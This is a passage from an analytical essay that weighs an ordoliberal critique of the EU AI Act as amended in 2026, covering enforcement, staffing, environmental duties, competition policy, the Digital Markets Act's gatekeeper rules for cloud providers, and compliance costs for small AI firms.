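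Another new task affects the independence of inspectors. When a high-risk system in the Office's remit needs outside assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. These will mostly be biometric systems. The provider still pays the fee but no longer chooses the inspector.

Wörsdörfer thus got a strong European enforcer, the AI Office, but it is part of the Commission, whose influence he wanted to reduce. The Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, but contains no comparable clause for the AI Office. Although the EU treaties oblige the Commission to be independent of governments, it also sets industrial policy and promotes the use of AI, so it has other goals to weigh against strict enforcement. By August 2029, the Commission must report on whether the EU needs a separate agency, which would be closer to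 his proposal.

### Staff and designations

Wörsdörfer's sixth criticism rests mainly on a staffing estimate that he considers far too low. In its impact assessment, the Commission estimated that enforcement would require 1 to 25 extra full-time posts per member state, or 27 to 675 across the EU. When he discusses reforms, Wörsdörfer refers to "the twenty-five full-time equivalent positions foreseen by the AIA", but 25 is the top of the range and comes from the impact assessment rather than the law.

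Wörsdörfer argues that an authority without its own experts has to rely on the companies it supervises or hire private contractors, and that both make regulatory capture more likely. In ordoliberal terms, the state needs to understand the market to act as market police. He wants supervisory authorities to have larger budgets and more data analysts, AI specialists and independent researchers.

The amended Act sets no minimum number of posts. Much like the draft, Article 70(3) requires states to provide "adequate" resources and enough permanent staff with expertise in AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Authorities can also call on the scientific panel, possibly for a fee. Every two years, states must report on their authorities' resources to the Commission, which passes the reports to the Board. The Act does not require anyone to publish them, so outsiders may struggle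 to check whether the original estimate was too low.

When the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned to employ more than 140 people there, over five times the highest staffing estimate for a single member state. That plan predates the 2026 amendment, which widened the Office's remit.

Many states were slow to name their authorities, which they had to do by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted single points of contact for eight of the 27 member states on the Commission's list in March 2026. The list, the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, includes contacts whose designation is still pending, marked with an asterisk.

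These delays support Wörsdörfer's doubts about national enforcement, but they do not prove that the authorities are understaffed. A state can be late because its ministries disagree about who should be in charge, and a regulator that already employs technical experts may need few new staff. The postponement of the high-risk rules also gives states more time to recruit.

### Energy, water and electronic waste

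The seventh criticism applies one of Eucken's regulating principles, the correction of negative external effects. Data centres use large amounts of electricity and water, cause greenhouse gas emissions and leave electronic waste. Wörsdörfer wants to replace the draft's voluntary codes of conduct with binding duties to reduce energy use, water use and waste.

The amended Act goes further than the Commission's proposal, mostly by requiring information:

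- **Documentation:** Annex XI requires providers of general-purpose models to record a model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must show this documentation to the authorities on request but need not publish it. The separate documentation for companies that build on the model does not have to include the figure, and neither covers water or waste.
- **Standards:** Article 40(2) of the 2024 Act told the Commission to request standards on the energy and resource use of high-risk systems and on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. Osborne Clarke finds it unclear whether the 2026 amendment deleted this passage. Article 112(6) still orders a review of the standards for general-purpose models by August 2028, including whether binding measures are necessary, which suggests that the legislators did not mean to drop them.
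- **Voluntary codes:** Article 95 encourages codes of conduct on environmental impact, with clear objectives and indicators to measure progress.
- **Incidents:** Providers of high-risk systems must report malfunctions that seriously harm the environment. Ordinary energy consumption doesn't count as a malfunction.

No provision requires providers to consume less, so the central demand remains unmet, though the AI Act may not be the right place for it. A carbon price makes everyone who causes emissions pay for them, whether they train models or smelt aluminium, and lets companies find the cheapest way to cut them. This is pure regulatory policy, whereas an energy limit for AI would single out one industry and require officials to decide how much electricity each model may use.

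The EU already puts a price on carbon through its emissions trading system. The system covers power stations, so the electricity that a European data centre buys from fossil-fuel plants includes a carbon cost. Wörsdörfer does not discuss this in the paper, and it weakens the case for separate limits. There is still a case for other measures, because the system doesn't cover a model that a company trains in Texas and sells in Europe, and it puts no price on water or discarded hardware. Another EU law requires larger data centres to report their energy and water use, but this requirement doesn't put a price on either.

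The table sets the five reforms against the amended Act.

| Criticism | Main reform sought | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural rights | Complaints, redress and liability | Partly met: rights to complain and to an explanation, but no claim to damages under the Act |
| Worker protection | Participation and a right to object | Mostly unmet: advance notice only, though states may go further |
| Institutional clarity | Clear division of tasks and a strong, independent AI Board | Partly met: a more independent Board, but the AI Office has the powers and there are more bodies |
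| Funding and staffing | More money and experts for authorities | Unclear: a general duty without figures, and many late designations |
| Sustainability | Binding duties to cut energy, water and waste | Mostly unmet: energy documentation and voluntary codes |

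## Market power, and whether the criticisms follow from ordoliberalism

None of the seven criticisms concerns market concentration, although correcting market power is one of Wörsdörfer's ten principles and the school exists largely because of a fear of private power. Küsters and Oakes (2021) describe the experience behind that fear in *Taming Giants*. Cartel agreements in Germany rose from 4 in 1865 to 2,100 in 1930, and from 1925 one conglomerate, I.G. Farben, dominated the chemical industry. Eucken saw a vicious circle in which powerful firms distort prices, the state intervenes more in response, and its interventions encourage firms to seek privileges that distort prices further.

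Wörsdörfer writes about imbalances of power in his assessment of the AI Act. For example, industry has more influence than consumer groups in the standards bodies, and employers have more power than their staff. But such imbalances can exist even in a market with hundreds of competing providers. Large technology companies matter to his argument mainly because their market power increases the risk of regulatory capture. He does not ask how few companies control the models and computing power that other developers need, or whether the Act would help or hurt their smaller rivals.

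### Competition policy as the other pillar

The omission partly reflects a division of labour. In *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0*, Wörsdörfer proposes a "digital bill of rights" based on nine ethical principles, ranging from human rights to sustainability. AI legislation and competition policy would put these principles into practice. He repeats the seven criticisms when discussing legislation, and gives competition policy the task of reducing big technology companies' power over consumers and smaller businesses.

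Suppose a large cloud company wants to buy the maker of a CV-screening tool. At present, the European Commission can block a merger only if it shows that the deal would significantly impede competition. Wörsdörfer's main proposals would change the case as follows:

- **Burden of proof:** If the deal could make the market more concentrated, the law would presume it illegal. The companies would have to prove that it does no harm or that its benefits to the public outweigh the harm.
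- **Later review:** Some years afterwards, the authority would examine what the acquisition had done to competition. It could order the cloud company to sell the CV business again.
- **Platform neutrality:** The cloud company would have to give rival CV tools the same access and terms on its platform as its own tool.
- **Break-ups:** As a last resort, the authority could split the cloud company itself.

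He also wants higher fines, rewards for whistle-blowers and better-funded, independent competition agencies.

Reversing the burden of proof addresses a real difficulty, because nobody can know whether an acquired young company would have grown into a serious rival. Küsters and Oakes argue that frequent acquisitions are one reason why plentiful venture capital has not produced more challengers to the largest firms. But parts of the plan conflict with the ordoliberal preference for predictable rules. Requiring companies to prove that a merger benefits society means they must persuade officials on a very open question, which gives them a reason to lobby. Reviewing mergers after completion would also leave companies unsure for years whether their deals will stand. Küsters and Oakes favour more "per se" rules, which prohibit a type of conduct outright. Such rules sometimes ban harmless deals,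 but they leave officials less discretion.

Wörsdörfer is also inconsistent about break-ups. In an article for ProMarket, a competition policy website at the University of Chicago, he compares Eucken with Louis Brandeis, the American Supreme Court justice who warned of a "curse of bigness", and concludes that sanctions should prioritise break-ups. In the companion paper, he treats them as a last resort. He also writes that Eucken and Brandeis wanted to prevent monopolies rather than supervise them once they existed. By that standard, competition policy is closer to the core of ordoliberalism than the AI Act is, because the Act regulates what companies sell and not the structure of the market.

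### How the Digital Markets Act works

The EU already has a law aimed at the largest platforms, the Digital Markets Act of 2022. Ordinary competition law requires an authority to define a market and examine a company's conduct case by case. As Massarotto (2026), in *Regulating Tech Titans*, explains, the Digital Markets Act bypasses this assessment and imposes duties and prohibitions by default on companies above a certain size. The procedure is roughly this:

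1. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has an annual turnover of at least 7.5 billion euros in the EU or a market value of at least 75 billion. It must also run a listed service, such as a search engine or an app store, with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU.
2. The Commission designates the company as a gatekeeper for that service. It can also designate a company that misses the thresholds, but only after a market investigation.
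3. The company has six months to comply. It may not, for instance, rank its own products above those of its rivals.
4. If it breaks the rules, the Commission can fine it up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, or 20 per cent for a repeat offence. Systematic breaches can lead to a forced sale of parts of the business.

Massarotto lists seven gatekeepers: Amazon, Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, ByteDance and Booking.

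Wörsdörfer sees promise in the Digital Markets Act but wants to "harden" it. In *The Digital Markets Act and E.U. Competition Policy* (2023), he notes that its fixed list of duties gives companies legal certainty. His main reservations concern the law's weak control of mergers, the risk of regulatory capture when the Commission works out the duties in dialogue with gatekeepers, and the undefined goal of "fairness". Massarotto counts fairness among the law's ordoliberal features, whereas Wörsdörfer suspects that it encourages officials to judge how the market distributes its gains. The disagreement depends on whether fairness means equal terms of access, which is an ordoliberal aim, or a fair share of the profits, which is not.

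The Digital Markets Act never mentions artificial intelligence, but Hacker, Cordes and Rochon (2023) argue in *Regulating Gatekeeper Artificial Intelligence and Data* that it contains the EU's most far-reaching rules for AI in the digital economy. When someone searches for shoes on Amazon, for example, a machine-learning model ranks the results. The AI Act does not treat such a model as high-risk, so its strictest requirements do not apply. The Digital Markets Act, however, requires gatekeepers such as Amazon to rank products fairly, and it restricts the data on which they can train their models. Hacker and colleagues wrote before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models were final, and those rules narrow the gap between the two laws somewhat. Their example still shows a limit of Wörsdörfer's assessment, because most of his reforms would not affect the AI on which the largest platforms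 make their money.

The Commission is considering whether the Digital Markets Act's gatekeeper rules should cover Amazon Web Services and Microsoft's Azure, from which many AI developers rent their computing power. It opened an investigation into both in November 2025. In June 2026, according to the Chinese technology site TMTPost, it reached the preliminary view that both should be gatekeepers, although neither meets the numerical thresholds. It pointed to their entrenched positions and the cost of switching to another provider. It also found that AI tools had become decisive when businesses choose a cloud provider, and that much of the growth in demand for AI stays within the two companies' own ecosystems.

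Stan (2026) reported in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* that a final decision was in draft. Pritchard (2026) reported in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* that the Commission had still not formally named AWS and Azure as gatekeepers on 6 December, though unnamed sources expected it to.

Designation by threshold is almost pure regulatory policy, since a company can work out in advance whether the law covers it. This case is awkward for an ordoliberal because designation below the threshold depends on the Commission's judgement. Euronews' *Brussels tightens rules on US cloud providers in tech sovereignty push* (2026) also described the June decision as part of a wider effort to reduce Europe's technological dependence. An ordoliberal could accept the designation if it rests on the criteria in the law, such as lock-in, and the courts can check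 it. If the Commission chose the two companies because they are American, it would be using a competition law for industrial policy.

### Ordoliberals or "experts"?

It is also somewhat unclear how ordoliberal the seven criticisms are. In the paper, Wörsdörfer introduces them as the concerns of "ordoliberals". In a summary for ProMarket, he lists the same seven points in the same order, but attributes them to "experts", calls the standpoint an "AI ethics perspective", and doesn't mention ordoliberalism. In his January 2024 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he keeps the word in the title but again credits the criticisms to experts. The criticisms evidently make sense without ordoliberal theory.

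The paper's references also suggest that the criticisms do not follow from ordoliberalism. Wörsdörfer takes most of them from AlgorithmWatch (a campaign group that studies automated decision-making), the European Parliament's researchers, and legal scholars such as Smuha, Ebers and Veale. He refers several times to "ordoliberal critics" of the draft, but also writes that the literature lacked an ordoliberal perspective. For these critics, he cites his own earlier articles or studies by other scholars, including one from a labour law journal. It would be more accurate to call them critics with whom an ordoliberal could agree.

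In Wörsdörfer's defence, a theory can supply its own reasons for a conclusion that other people reach differently. A human rights lawyer may want independent auditors because biased software violates rights, while an ordoliberal may want them because an inspector who depends on the company puts a public task under private control. Because the conclusions overlap, though, each criticism needs to be checked to see whether an ordoliberal principle supports it and whether that principle also favours his remedy over the alternatives.

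The criticism of enforcement follows from ordoliberalism, because a state that acts as market police cannot leave inspection to the companies it polices. But this principle does not clearly require an audit of every system, since heavier liability or unannounced public inspections might serve the same purpose.

Procedural rights have even better support. The liability principle is of little use to a person who cannot sue. Wörsdörfer could have made a more distinctively ordoliberal argument for these rights than anything he writes about complaints under the AI Act. In his article on the Digital Markets Act, he cites the view that private enforcement is essential to Böhm's "private law society", in which people deal with each other as legal equals and nobody has privileges. An applicant who can take a software company to court is its equal in this sense.

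The criticism about democratic control follows from ordoliberal theory, but the main remedy does not. Ordoliberals have good reason to object when industry writes its own rules. Wörsdörfer wants to bring unions, consumer groups and campaigners into the standards bodies, but his complaint that lobbyists represent only a fraction of society also applies to these groups. A stricter ordoliberal would ask elected institutions to settle the value questions and leave only technical matters to the standards bodies.

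On worker protection, Wörsdörfer can cite Eucken's support for unions as a counterweight to employers. This justifies giving workers more bargaining power in general, but not necessarily letting an individual refuse a particular tool. The criticisms about institutional clarity and funding follow from ordoliberalism but aren't distinctive to it, since almost anyone who wants a law to work wants its supervisors to know their tasks and have enough staff. Subsidiarity does add a preference for keeping the work close to the member states.

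The **sustainability** criticism follows directly from the ordoliberal aim of correcting negative external effects, but Wörsdörfer's remedy is again doubtful. In the companion paper he names carbon taxes and emissions trading as ordoliberal instruments, yet in both papers he asks for special duties on AI providers.

The standard is also flexible. The article on the Digital Markets Act lists ten principles and credits them to the same 2022 article as the list in the AI Act paper, but the two lists differ. The Digital Markets Act list includes merger review and break-ups, while only the AI Act list includes subsidiarity and external effects. It is reasonable for Wörsdörfer to present the principles that matter for the law at hand, but doing so also makes it easier to find a principle for almost any criticism.

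### An ordoliberal case against the Act

Ordoliberalism could also support a much less favourable view of strict AI regulation. In his account of process policy, Wörsdörfer warns that a heavy regulatory load and wide official discretion attract lobbyists, and the Act has some of both. Its requirements fill many pages, but they leave open what counts as an "acceptable" risk. The Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list, and the AI Office can close cases by negotiating commitments. Wörsdörfer mentions the problem only briefly, when he warns that poor coordination among supervisors could worsen concerns about process policy.

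Several of the reforms Wörsdörfer discusses would expand regulation under the Act. He wants the EU database to include all AI systems, so even the maker of a spam filter would have to register. He wants the Commission to be able to extend the list of banned practices, though only after broad consultation. In a footnote he reports, without objecting, a proposal to require an impact assessment for every AI application and then decide "on a case-by-case basis" whether to ban it or treat it as high-risk. That proposal is very close to what he defines elsewhere as process policy.

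The other part of the argument is that strict rules can protect large companies from competitors. Testing, documentation and quality management cost much the same whether a product has fifty customers or five thousand, and a large company can spread that cost over more sales. In an invented example, two companies sell similar CV-screening tools for 10,000 euros per customer a year, and each spends 100,000 euros a year on compliance.

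| | Small company | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 50 | 5,000 |
| Annual revenue | €500,000 | €50 million |
| Compliance cost per customer | €2,000 | €20 |
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 20% | 0.2% |
| The same share with a yearly outside audit for €40,000 | 28% | 0.28% |

The small company has to charge 1,980 euros more per customer to cover the same work. Wörsdörfer's most important reform, an outside audit, raises the difference to 2,772 euros. If the small company goes out of business, the law will have increased the market power that ordoliberals want to correct.

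How serious this is depends on the actual costs. The Commission's 2021 proposal estimated that compliance would cost 6,000 to 7,000 euros for an average high-risk system worth about 170,000 euros, plus 3,000 to 7,500 euros for verification. Even if the highest total, 14,500 euros, recurred every year, it would take only about 3 per cent of the small company's revenue and 0.03 per cent of the large one's. The small company's share would still be a hundred times larger, but the burden would be far less likely to drive it out of the market. However, the estimate is an untested forecast.

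Wörsdörfer's principles also allow the reply that a duty to test every hiring tool binds all providers alike, so even a long list of such duties is still regulatory policy. The principle of correcting external effects supports these duties too, because a small provider that skips the tests can charge a lower price by shifting costs to rejected applicants. Food hygiene rules also weigh more heavily on a small restaurant than on a chain, but few people would exempt the small restaurant.

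This reply works for clear duties on systems that can do serious harm. It is much weaker for negotiated commitments, where officials have discretion, and for the proposal to register every AI system. A spam filter does little harm to outsiders, so there is little to justify the burden that registration would put on its maker.

To reduce the disadvantage, the EU's 2024 Act allows small companies simplified documentation, lower maximum fines and reduced fees for outside assessments. This helps to keep markets open, but it also treats companies differently by size, which is in tension with the principle of freedom from privileges. Free testing software and document templates, available to every provider, would lower the fixed cost without favouring small companies.

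Scholars in the tradition today disagree about how active the state should be. Anselm Küsters, who heads the digitalisation department at the Centre for European Policy, considers private power just as dangerous as state power and thinks the Digital Markets Act goes in the right direction. But in the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory's interview *From market failure to a question of democracy* (2026), he also calls on governments to become anchor customers for open-source software and "frugal" AI models. This could give small providers more sales across which to spread their compliance costs. It would also make the state a major buyer with preferences about which technology succeeds, whereas Wörsdörfer wants it to set the rules without taking part in the market.

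Compliance costs make competition policy more important in either case. A small provider that cannot afford to comply with the AI Act may sell itself to a large one, and a reversed burden of proof would require the buyer to justify the acquisition.
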